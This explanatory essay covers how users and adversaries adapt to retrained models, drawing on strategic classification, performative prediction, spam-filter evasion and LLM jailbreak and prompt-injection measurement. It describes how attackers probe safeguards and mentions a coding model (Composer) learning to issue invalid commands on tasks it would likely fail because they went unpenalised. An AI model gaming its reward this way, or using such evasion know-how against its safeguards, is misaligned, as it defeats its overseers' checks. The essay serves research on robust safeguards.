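# How Users and Adversaries Adapt to Each Retrained AI Model

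## The loop between a deployed model, its users and its next version

A developer trains a machine-learning model on examples and releases it to people who can see, at least roughly, what it rewards and what it blocks, and who change their behaviour in response. A job applicant learns which words a résumé screener scores highly and uses them, and a chatbot user rephrases a request that was refused. The developer then retrains the model on new examples of this changed behaviour and releases the new version, and people adapt again. It is an open question whether this process eventually settles or the developer always lags behind.

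Several fields study parts of this cycle. Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features (the measured attributes the classifier uses) and get a better decision. Performative prediction studies predictions that influence what they predict, and adversarial machine learning studies attackers who probe a model to get past it. All three are relevant to large language models. Developers add safeguards against certain requests, and some users look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Kumari notes in *Explained*, a November 2026 primer, that developers update their safeguards as new techniques emerge and that the techniques change too.

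A version is one trained state of a model or its safeguards, used until the next retraining or patch. A patch is a retraining or safeguard update that a developer makes to block behaviour already seen.

### One turn of the loop

Email spam went through this cycle early, and Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes it as of around 2003. The earliest spam had predictable subject lines, so filters could catch it by checking message headers. Once such filters became common and others began to scan message bodies for telltale words, spammers broke up those words with stray punctuation and invisible formatting code. Human readers barely notice these changes, but a program that matches whole words misses the altered ones.

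Filter designers then used the messages that got through as evidence. Some wrote software that stripped out the stray punctuation before scanning and also counted it as a further sign of spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with ordinary English words to mislead filters that weigh how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Fawcett concluded that spammers would eventually find a way around any new filter. He supported this with examples but did not measure how quickly each evasion came or how much spam it let through, both of which matter a good deal for whether the filter's owner is losing.

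Some products now run the loop several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it. In the company's own comparisons, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This is an especially favorable setting for the loop, because programmers who want working code have little reason to trick the model.

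### Whose doing is the shift?

Distribution shift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Much of it has nothing to do with the model. Spam filters, for example, did not cause the sudden flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men and soon ended. They also did not cause the swings in one user's mail, cited by Fawcett, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% in a single month.

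But spammers would have had no reason to break up words if nobody had been filtering for whole words. A change in the data is a response to the model if the data would not have changed in the same way under a different model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) formalizes this with a distribution map, a function that gives, for each model a developer might deploy, the data that people produce in response to it. If the map gives the same data for every model, the usual theory of machine learning applies. Otherwise, the developer's choice of model this month partly determines next month's data.

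Sethi and Kantardzic's *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes three features of drift caused by an attacker: only the malicious examples change, the changes depend on the deployed classifier, and they push it towards failure. Retraining as though the drift were not adversarial therefore falls short, because the attacker will study the retrained classifier too. The paper also argues that if the defender's choice of model shapes later attacks, the defender can choose a model whose likely failures are easy to notice. Their system recovered quickly from simulated attacks of this kind while asking humans to label under 6% of the data on average, but real attackers may be harder to counter.

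### Four ways of responding

People can respond to a decision rule in several ways. The best is real improvement. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies to raise a test score and ends up knowing more. Another response is gaming, which means changing the model's inputs without changing what the developer wants it to measure.

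Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the line between the two exact. They take a software company that screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the screen has improved them; if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, it has produced a pile of contributions and no extra skill. Formally, let Y be the quality of interest and f the classifier. The improvement that f brings about is

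I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before],

and f encourages gaming when I(f) is zero or less. The response here is a best response, the change that brings a person the most benefit after its cost. Costs matter as much as causes. A classifier that looks only at a by-product of skill can still make people more skilled, provided that the cheapest way to raise the by-product is to get better at the job. Nor is gaming always a wrong. Miller and colleagues mention the argument that it can be a legitimate way for people to keep some control over a rule that judges them.

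People respond to language models in two ways that the hiring example doesn't capture well. An ordinary user whose harmless request is mistakenly refused may reword it or find another way around the refusal. An attacker wants what the safeguard is meant to withhold, and uses each refusal to learn where the boundary lies.

A user with a harmless purpose and an attacker can send identical text. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out what the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model should block, and acknowledged that many high-risk cybersecurity requests are also the daily work of security professionals. The difference lies in who is asking and with what authorization, and the message may not show either. This complicates retraining, because a harmless user's rewording of a blocked request is evidence that the rule is too strict, while an attacker's is evidence that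 it is too loose. A developer who mistakes one for the other will adjust the rule in the wrong direction.

### Counting the errors

Developers often screen requests or answers with a safety classifier, a separate model they can update without retraining the main one. The classifier's false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

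Combining false positives and misses into one error rate is misleading because the rate can change when the classifier hasn't. Suppose a spam filter misses 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. It gets about 2.3% of messages wrong on a day when 32% of the mail is spam, and 4.6% wrong on a day when 90% is. The two errors also aren't equally bad. Fawcett assumed for illustration that losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as letting spam through. Anthropic leans the other way on cybersecurity, accepting more false positives to get fewer misses. Its classifiers block a band of requests that are probably fine, which it calls a safety margin, and it made the band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

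Testers who attack a model report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the blocked output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare these rates when they should not, because the studies use different attacks, standards of success or ways of counting. The number of tries alone can change the rate greatly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the safety company Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model processes. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time and the most vulnerable 94.3% of the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to roughly 0.16% and 17% per try. Real attackers learn from their failures,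 so their tries are probably not independent, and the conversion is only a rough guide.

A developer who replays last month's attacks against this month's version learns only whether the patch blocks those attacks. Adaptive attackers study the current defence and change their methods to beat it, so they will be using different attacks.

### Why keep training at all

Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, see continual retraining as a way to fix a different fault.

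A model can learn the wrong goal in training and show no sign of it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, such as one that still avoids obstacles but heads for the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts a case in which an agent learned to collect keys that opened boxes. At test time it kept collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. Collecting keys and opening boxes had gone together in training, so both goals were rewarded and the data did not distinguish them. Greater skill does not fix this, and can make it worse by making the pursuit of the wrong goal more efficient. Data from situations in which the two goals call for different behavior would help, and deployment supplies such data.

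Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) argues that retraining can handle changing inputs when the stakes are low. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect data and retrain. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until the developer trains it on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm in total.

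Formally, let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, k the delay (counted in decisions) before training catches up with new data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to come within O(ρk√T), meaning some constant multiple of ρk√T, of the total value that an aligned model would have achieved. Quadrupling the number of decisions therefore only doubles the allowed total shortfall and halves the allowed average per decision. To reach this bound, Christiano scores each decision by the value that would follow if the system made that choice and then behaved well from then on. With this scoring, the shortfalls of the single decisions add up exactly to the shortfall of the whole deployment. This reduces the long-run problem to the standard one of learning online from a stream of examples, for which the usual training method has a √T guarantee.

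That guarantee holds when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in) and the model used for comparison stays fixed. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano argues heuristically that something similar holds for them. His argument also depends on a perfect objective, which is a strong assumption. Cursor's loop had an imperfect one. Its engineers originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these commands were never penalized, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. More training on the same reward would have entrenched the habit, so the engineers had to change the reward.

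Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still use this argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to claim that the error rate of an AI research agent would not drift upward after deployment. To keep the stakes low, their design has the agent work in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, before the developers reset it. They say the claim fails where a few errors could cause large harm. The agent gets its tasks from the company's own staff, who have no wish to break it.

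A model open to the public loses that protection. Retraining helps only if past corrections improve the model on future inputs. Christiano's sketch assumes this by comparing the deployed model with a fixed model that does well on the whole stream of inputs, so that each correction brings the deployed model closer to it. He thinks similar methods can handle a comparison model that changes. But adaptive users choose inputs that the last correction did not reach, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best available model helps little if that model also does badly on those inputs.

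Corrections probably vary a great deal in how well they carry over to other attacks. Spam filters that learned to treat stray punctuation as suspicious got better at catching every spammer who used the trick, whatever the product. At the other extreme, Sethi and Kantardzic discuss attackers who know the training data so well that their inputs look just like legitimate ones. Retraining on the same features then doesn't help, and the defender has to find new ones.

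The stakes may not be low either. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, a single output, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, can be grave enough to require a response. For a model that can produce such an output, ρ is large, and training the error away afterwards does not recover the loss.

### What settling would mean

Whether the loop settles is really three questions, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the others.

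A developer might retrain a model on data influenced by the last version and get the same model back, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a stable point. Such a model is the best one for the data that results from its own deployment, but it may still make many errors.

The error rate can level off even while the model keeps changing. For example, a spam filter's owner might patch it every week while its users see the same small amount of spam all year. That would be stable enough for most users.

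Attacking a model can still be worth the effort when the success rate is low. An attack that works once in 650 tries costs under seven dollars per success if each try costs a cent. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore ranks safeguards by how much it costs to break them reliably. In its tests, two of four leading models were broken for under $300 each, and the other two withstood the attacks.

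The value of a successful jailbreak can change, as can the effort it takes. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a system for rating jailbreaks, based partly on what new capability they unlock. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to the scores that security teams give to software flaws. Anthropic's earlier draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Attacks of that kind could therefore become rarer with no change to the safeguards, and a developer who had just released a patch might easily attribute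 the decline to the patch.

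## How people change their behaviour to get the decision they want

Whether the loop settles depends first on how people respond to a rule change. Researchers usually model one such response as a two-move game in which the developer commits to a rule, and each person then decides whether to change the information about them that the rule uses.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering, one of the field's first examples, as a contest between a filter's designer and an adversary who can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Each alteration reduces the adversary's payoff, and getting a message through increases it. The adversary looks for the alterations that get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through. Some messages aren't worth disguising, because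 an advertisement that has been edited too much no longer sells anything. A designer who can predict these choices can train a filter on the altered messages before anyone sends them.

In spam tests, Dalvi and colleagues found that such a filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But they mostly studied one move by each side, and assumed that both sides knew everything relevant, including the filter itself and each other's costs. They conceded this is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess at what it didn't know.

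### The developer moves first

Spammers who can test messages against a filter choose what to send after seeing how the filter behaves. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore models the developer as a leader who commits to a filter, and the sender as a follower who sees the filter and responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible filter, then chooses the filter that does best after that response.

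They also questioned the common assumption that an adversary wants to do the developer as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants to make money, which isn't the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, and a developer who prepares for pure malice may end up with a worse filter. Their experiments support this. They trained several filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later email from four collections. A filter designed for self-interested senders was significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Compared with a filter designed for worst-case senders, it was better in 48 and worse in 9.

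The spammers who wrote the test messages had never seen any of these filters. The results therefore show that anticipating a response helped with ordinary changes in spam over the years, but not how well the filters would do against spammers who were responding to them. On the one collection that covered only about three months, most of the methods performed about equally well.

Most later work uses the model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper starts from a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose pupils, but once parents knew this, they could buy books that nobody reads.

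In the model, a person has features x, and the developer publishes a rule f that returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Changing the features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). The person's best response is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2. A rejected person finds the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted and makes it if it costs less than 2. Everyone else keeps their original features. The developer wants the decision after any changes, f(Δ(x)), to match the correct decision for the person's original features, h(x), as often as possible. Since h depends only on the original features, changing them never makes a person more deserving, so every change in this model is gaming.

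The developer's problem is easy to solve if costs are separable, meaning that c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, each set of features has a single cost, as a collection of books has a price. The cost of moving to a higher-cost set is the difference between the two, and moving to a lower-cost set costs nothing. Anyone willing to move to some accepted set would also be willing to move to the one with the lowest cost, so the developer loses nothing by using a simple cutoff on cost. A cutoff of t lets in everyone with c₁(x) > t − 2. The developer can try different cutoffs on a sample of people, count the errors that would remain after everyone responded, and keep the cutoff with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best possible accuracy with a manageable number of examples. They also show that with other kinds of costs, even getting close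 to the best rule can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. This is fairly reasonable for books, which people can give away. It fits written requests less well, since changing the wording can take work in both directions.

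### A cutoff of 60 and a cutoff of 70

Suppose one person has each whole score from 0 to 100, people who score 60 or above are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 10 points to pass. Raising a score doesn't make anyone more qualified.

With a cutoff of 60, the ten unqualified people who score from 50 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and get in. With a cutoff of 70, they would need at least 11 more points, so they don't try. The developer then makes no errors, but the ten qualified people who score from 60 to 69 have to raise their scores to 70 to get in.

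| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Points qualified people need, in total | Average per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 1.34 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 120 | 2.93 |

At every cutoff from 60 to 70, the people who change their scores raise them by a combined 55 points. At a cutoff of 60, all of these people are unqualified, and at a cutoff of 70, all of them are qualified.

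*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the last column the social burden, the average effort that a qualified person would need to be accepted. The average includes qualified people who decide not to make the effort, such as the five whom a cutoff of 75 shuts out. The paper proves that the trade-off in the table is general. The cutoff that would be most accurate if nobody responded is 60 here. Any rule that is more accurate than this one after people respond also puts a higher burden on qualified people. The proof assumes that it takes effort to look more likely to be qualified and no effort to look less likely.

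Each one-point rise between 60 and 70 keeps out one more unqualified person, but adds more to the burden on qualified people than the last. The rise from 60 to 61 adds one point in total to that burden, and the rise from 69 to 70 adds ten. A developer who gives the burden any weight might therefore stop before 70. Milli and colleagues give the example of universities that stop requiring admissions tests because the scores would improve their decisions very little, while the tests can cost applicants hundreds of dollars.

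Lower cutoffs are also worth considering for a strategic reason. With a cutoff of 65, eleven people end up at exactly 65, and six of them are qualified, so a developer would still rather accept the group than reject it. With a cutoff of 64, only five of the eleven are qualified, so the developer would rather reject them. The cutoffs from 65 to 70 are Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Milli and colleagues prove that the equilibria always form a range whose top is the first mover's best cutoff, and that the lower ones are less of a burden.

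Anthropic's safety margin for cybersecurity requests is like the higher cutoff in that people whose harmless requests fall within it have to reword them, show that they have authorization, or go without help.

How much honest people have to change their behaviour depends on how many of them are near the cutoff. In Brückner and Scheffer's model of email, legitimate senders hardly have to change anything. At the setting that penalised changes least, the calculated best response added about 15 words to the average spam message and deleted about 18, but added fewer than two words to the average legitimate message and deleted fewer than two.

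### Who pays for the higher cutoff

The burden may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and Milli and colleagues study two ways in which this can happen.

In the first, qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. For example, an employer might count grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Qualified applicants who are not native speakers will make more of these errors even if they are just as careful. More of them will fall just short of the cutoff, and they will have to raise their scores by more when it rises. Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how hard it is to raise a score, the gap between the two groups' burdens grows with the cutoff.

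In the second case, the groups have the same scores but one has a higher cost of changing them. If a point costs one group κ times as much as the other, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with the lower cost, so it also grows with the cutoff. Suppose that some people in the example face twice the cost per point and so can raise their scores by only 5 points. With a cutoff of 70, those of them who score from 60 to 64 are qualified but can't get in, while others with the same scores can. A cutoff of 60 would let them all in without having to raise their scores.

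Milli and colleagues also used 301,536 American credit scores, scaled from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When the researchers raised the loan cutoff, the calculated burden on creditworthy black borrowers grew faster than the burden on creditworthy white ones. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to gain a point. The gap in burden widened with the cutoff under every assumption they tried.

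*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that subsidies meant to help a disadvantaged group change its features can leave both groups worse off. Because the subsidy makes those changes easier, the developer may raise the cutoff. Members of the other group who were previously accepted by mistake then lose their places, and some members of the subsidized group also do worse while none do better. This can happen even if the developer considers wrongly rejecting someone twice as bad as wrongly accepting someone.

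*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a different kind of subsidy. This subsidy lowers the cost of recourse, the steps that a decision-maker recommends to people it has rejected, but not the cost of manipulation. Once such subsidies are large enough, further increases narrow the gap between the groups. The effect of a subsidy seems to depend heavily on whether it also lowers the cost of manipulation.

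Developers can also train a model to reduce the burden. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term for social outcomes to the training objective, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for better outcomes. This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide how many more people the model may wrongly accept in return for a given reduction in the burden.

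### When the extra points are real

Suppose that people in the example raise their scores by studying, and that anyone who reaches 60 this way becomes qualified. With a cutoff of 60, the ten people who score from 50 to 59 study until they are qualified, and the developer accepts nobody by mistake. A cutoff of 70 is just as accurate, but those ten people can't reach it, so they don't study and remain unqualified. The stricter cutoff was right when people gamed their scores, but here it would discourage ten people from improving, and a developer who looked only at error rates would see no difference between the two cutoffs.

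Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, explain how gaming and improvement change the data differently. They divide the features a classifier can use into causal ones, which affect the true outcome, and correlative ones, which are merely associated with a cause the developer can't observe.

If the classifier uses only correlative features, people's responses change both how many people have a given score and what that score means. When people game a cutoff of 60, eleven people end up at 60 and only one of them is qualified. More data on this group doesn't help the developer tell them apart, because their scores are identical. Data from before people responded does help. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that a developer who knows the original distribution, and how people respond, can work out the best possible classifier.

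If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, people's responses to it change how many people have each score but not the chance that someone with that score is qualified. When people study, eleven people also end up at 60, and all of them are qualified.

Real classifiers usually use both kinds of feature and so face both shifts. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm tries to balance them, partly by estimating how common each combination of features was to begin with and by learning from how users responded to earlier versions of the classifier. They assume that the developer knows in advance which features are causal, that users respond rationally, and that everyone knows how hard it is for users to change each feature. They tested the algorithm on synthetic data and on real data with simulated responses, so it's not clear how well it would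 work with real people.

Knowing in advance which features are causal is hard. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that make people improve is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose a developer knows that open-source contributions and engineering skill are linked but not which causes the other, and asks for a classifier that will raise people's skill when they can change only their contributions. Such a classifier exists only if contributions cause skill. Anyone who could always answer such requests correctly could therefore find the direction of every causal link in a system, with one request per link. Data collected without experiments generally isn't enough to find these directions.

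The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. This isn't always true, since a change may make outcomes more variable without raising their average. Miller and colleagues also stress that they haven't proved good incentives impossible. A developer can run experiments to find out what causes what.

They prove a similar result about the costs in Milli and colleagues' model. Working out from data which changes raise a person's chance of being qualified, and so should be costly, also requires solving a causal problem. The trade-off between accuracy and burden is therefore harder to calculate in practice than in theory.

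For a chatbot's safeguards, the wording of a request is mostly a correlative feature, because rewording a request doesn't change the user's purpose or authorize them to do what they are asking about. Rewording is therefore closer to the gaming version of the example, and safeguards that judge wording alone will tend to lose accuracy as users learn which wordings get through.

### Wrong guesses about costs

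A cutoff of 70 makes no errors in the example only because the developer knows exactly how many points people will add to their scores. If they will add up to 15 points, the cutoff admits the five unqualified people who originally score from 55 to 59. If they will add only up to 5, it rejects the five qualified people who originally score from 60 to 64. Each point of misjudgment adds one error, so a wrong estimate can still lead to fewer errors than assuming that people won't change their scores.

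Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier designed to anticipate gaming on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used their judgement to set how hard each of 15 features was to change, then simulated spammers for whom the true difficulty was different. Their classifier did better than a standard one that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming and the assumed difficulty was substantially wrong. Combining the two classifiers often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. But the researchers still assumed that spammers would respond optimally to the true difficulty of changing each feature.

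People may not be able to find their best response. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that, even with a common family of distance-based costs, finding it can take a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n measures the size of the problem. At n = 40, 2ⁿ/√n exceeds 100 billion. This is a worst-case result, and a person may find a good response without finding the best one.

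Some of the theory holds even when people do not respond optimally. Miller and colleagues assume only that people get a fixed fraction, possibly a small one, of the largest net benefit available to them. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally, which is partly why they measure the burden by how much effort a qualified person would need to make rather than by what people actually do. Their result about accuracy still depends on optimal responses, however, and a developer who expects them will set the cutoff too high if people are less skilful.

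### When people don't know the rule

Developers often keep their rules secret. In the example, this would work very well, at least at first. If nobody knows the cutoff and nobody changes their score, a cutoff of 60 makes no errors and puts no burden on honest people. A secret cutoff of 70 would wrongly reject the ten qualified people who score from 60 to 69, because they wouldn't know they needed more points.

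People may also be wrong about the rule. If everyone believes the cutoff is 60 when it is 70, unqualified people gain nothing by raising their scores, and ten qualified people are unexpectedly rejected. If everyone believes it is 70 when it is 60, the developer makes no errors, but qualified people do 55 points of unnecessary work. A reputation for strictness can keep unqualified people out as well as actual strictness does, but it makes honest people do just as much extra work.

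More often, some people know the rule and others don't. If 30% of people at every score know the cutoff and the rest leave their scores alone, a cutoff of 60 produces three errors on average and a cutoff of 70 produces seven. If 80% know, a cutoff of 60 produces eight errors and a cutoff of 70 produces two. The cutoff of 70 produces fewer errors once more than half of people know.

Milli and colleagues suggest that developers start with the lower cutoff and raise it gradually as people learn how the rule works. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In the example, switching from 60 to 70 in one step when half the people know the rule would produce fewer errors than raising the cutoff in line with the share who know it. But a developer rarely knows that share, and a gradual rise is safer if the estimate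 could be far off.

People who know the rule are also unlikely to be a random sample. Milli and colleagues point to high-achieving students from low-income families in the United States, many of whom don't apply to selective colleges even though financial aid often makes these colleges cheaper for them. The students seem to lack information that wealthier families have. Keeping a rule secret can therefore put some people at the same kind of disadvantage as higher costs do, because people with good connections learn the rule sooner.

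Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable defence. Information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. Someone who could submit any score and see the result would find a cutoff between 0 and 100 in at most seven tries by repeatedly halving the remaining range. A model that uses thousands of features is much harder to map, but an attacker needs to find only one input that gets the desired decision. Hardt and colleagues hope that rules designed with gaming in mind can work about as well when public as secret rules do, but accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret.

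The people a hidden rule is meant to stop have the most reason to probe it. Suppose that in the example all the unqualified people have worked out the cutoff and none of the qualified people have. A cutoff of 60 then accepts ten unqualified people, a cutoff of 70 rejects ten qualified ones, and every cutoff in between also makes ten errors. If the developer had published the cutoff of 70, there would have been no errors, but qualified people would have had to do the 55 points of work.

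## Retraining on the behaviour the last version caused

A developer who can predict how people will respond to every possible rule can choose the best one directly. Few can, so most gather the data that the current version produced, find the rule that would have made the fewest errors on it, and deploy that rule. In the earlier cutoff example, there is one person at each score from 0 to 100, those with an original score of 60 or above are qualified, and everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points to pass, without becoming any more qualified.

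The developer starts with a cutoff of 60. The ten unqualified people who can reach 60 do so, joining the one qualified person already there. The developer later learns that ten of the eleven people at 60 were unqualified. It can't separate them by score, but a cutoff of 61 would have turned away all eleven and wrongly rejected only one, so it raises the cutoff to 61.

The person at 50 now gives up, because passing would take 11 points. The people from 51 to 60 move to 61, where the group now contains two qualified and nine unqualified people. A cutoff of 62 would have made two errors on this data, so the developer raises the cutoff again.

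| Cutoff in force | Unqualified people it admits | Qualified people at the cutoff | Best cutoff on the resulting data | Errors the developer expects from that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 61 | 1 |
| 61 | 9 | 2 | 62 | 2 |
| 62 | 8 | 3 | 63 | 3 |
| 63 | 7 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 64 | 6 | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| 65 | 5 | 6 | 65 | 5 |

With the cutoff at 65, rejecting the group would cause six errors and admitting it causes five, so the developer keeps that cutoff. This version and every later one therefore admit five unqualified people whom a cutoff of 70 would reject.

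Before the developer set the cutoff at 65, its forecasts were badly wrong. It expected one error from the cutoff of 61 and got nine. At 65 it expects five errors and gets five. The developer sees no sign of a problem in its records, and a larger sample would only confirm that 65 is the right cutoff for the people it sees.

Starting a little too strict is also worse in the long run than starting exactly right, although retraining was supposed to correct the mistake. A developer who starts at 70 sees eleven qualified people at the cutoff, makes no errors and stays there. One who starts at 75 finds five rejected qualified people between 60 and 64 and no unqualified people in that range, lowers the cutoff to 60 to admit them, then raises it to 65 like everyone else.

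The climb ends at 65 only because this developer keeps its current cutoff when no other would produce fewer errors on the data. Nobody is left between 55 and 64, so every cutoff from 55 to 65 produces the same five errors. A developer who broke the tie by choosing the middle of the gap would return to 60, and the climb would repeat indefinitely.

### Stable points and optima

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, working with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, call this procedure repeated risk minimization, "risk" being the average loss. Write θ for a model, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an example z, and D(θ) for the data that the distribution map D gives for θ. Each round, the developer computes

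θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ(current)).

A company that retrains a safety classifier each month on last month's requests is doing roughly this.

A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged. The performative optimum is the model that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ), so each candidate is evaluated on the data it would cause. In the cutoff example, the stable points are the cutoffs from 65 to 70, which are also the Nash equilibria, and the optimum is 70.

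In that case the optimum is stable, but it need not be. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show this with a biased coin, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with groups of people. Suppose 60% of one group would answer yes to a question, and a published forecast pulls the group towards it, so that another 3% of the group say yes for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A second group mirrors the first, with 40% saying yes. For the first group, a forecast of 60% leads to 63% saying yes, a forecast of 63% leads to 63.9%, and retraining settles at about 64.3%, where the forecast matches the result.

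The forecast with the lowest squared error is 75%, even though it is wrong, since only 67.5% of the group then say yes. It pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual answers easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from about 0.230 to 0.225. Retraining would undo this within a few rounds, because the developer would see 67.5% in the data and correct the forecast. A developer judged only on squared error would prefer to keep the 75% forecast, though that doesn't establish that it is the better one to use.

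### When retraining converges

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's main theorem gives conditions under which retraining reaches a single stable point from any start. It uses three numbers.

The sensitivity ε limits how much people's behaviour can shift when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data sets that result from deploying them must be at most εd apart. The distance between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the examples in one set must move to turn it into the other.

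The other two describe the loss. Its gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as the developer changes the model's parameters. The smoothness β is the most the gradient can change when either an example or the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

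If ε < γ/β, retraining converges.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart and asks how far apart their retrained successors can be. The data they cause differ by at most εd. So at any fixed model, the average gradients on the two data sets differ by at most βεd. Now take the successor of the second model. It sits at the bottom of the bowl for the second data set, where the gradient is zero, so its gradient on the first data set is at most βεd. On the first data set the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom, which is the first model's successor. The two successors are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Choosing the stable point as one of the two shows that every other model closes in on it. (If the developer limits the parameters to some range, the bottom may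 lie at the edge and the gradient there needn't be zero, but a similar argument works.)

The speed of convergence depends heavily on how far εβ/γ is below 1. Retraining can take 7 rounds to cut the distance to the stable point to 1% of its starting value when εβ/γ is 0.5, 44 rounds when it is 0.9, and 459 when it is 0.99.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a family of problems that makes the ratio easy to see. The model x and the data z are points in the same space, the loss is half the squared distance between them, and people who face the model x produce data at g(x). Retraining then returns g(x). Let x be a single number and let g(x) = 1 + ax. Here β and γ are both 1, and ε is the absolute value of a.

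| a | Versions, starting from 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows by 1 each time; no stable point exists |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Grows ever faster |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates around the stable point at 0.5 |

With a = 1.5, there is a stable point at −2, which is also the optimum because its loss is zero. Each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by 1.5, so a developer who started at −1.9 would move to −1.85, then to −1.775, and keep moving away. But anyone who had recorded the first three versions could work out the line relating each version to the next, solve x = 1 + 1.5x and deploy −2 directly.

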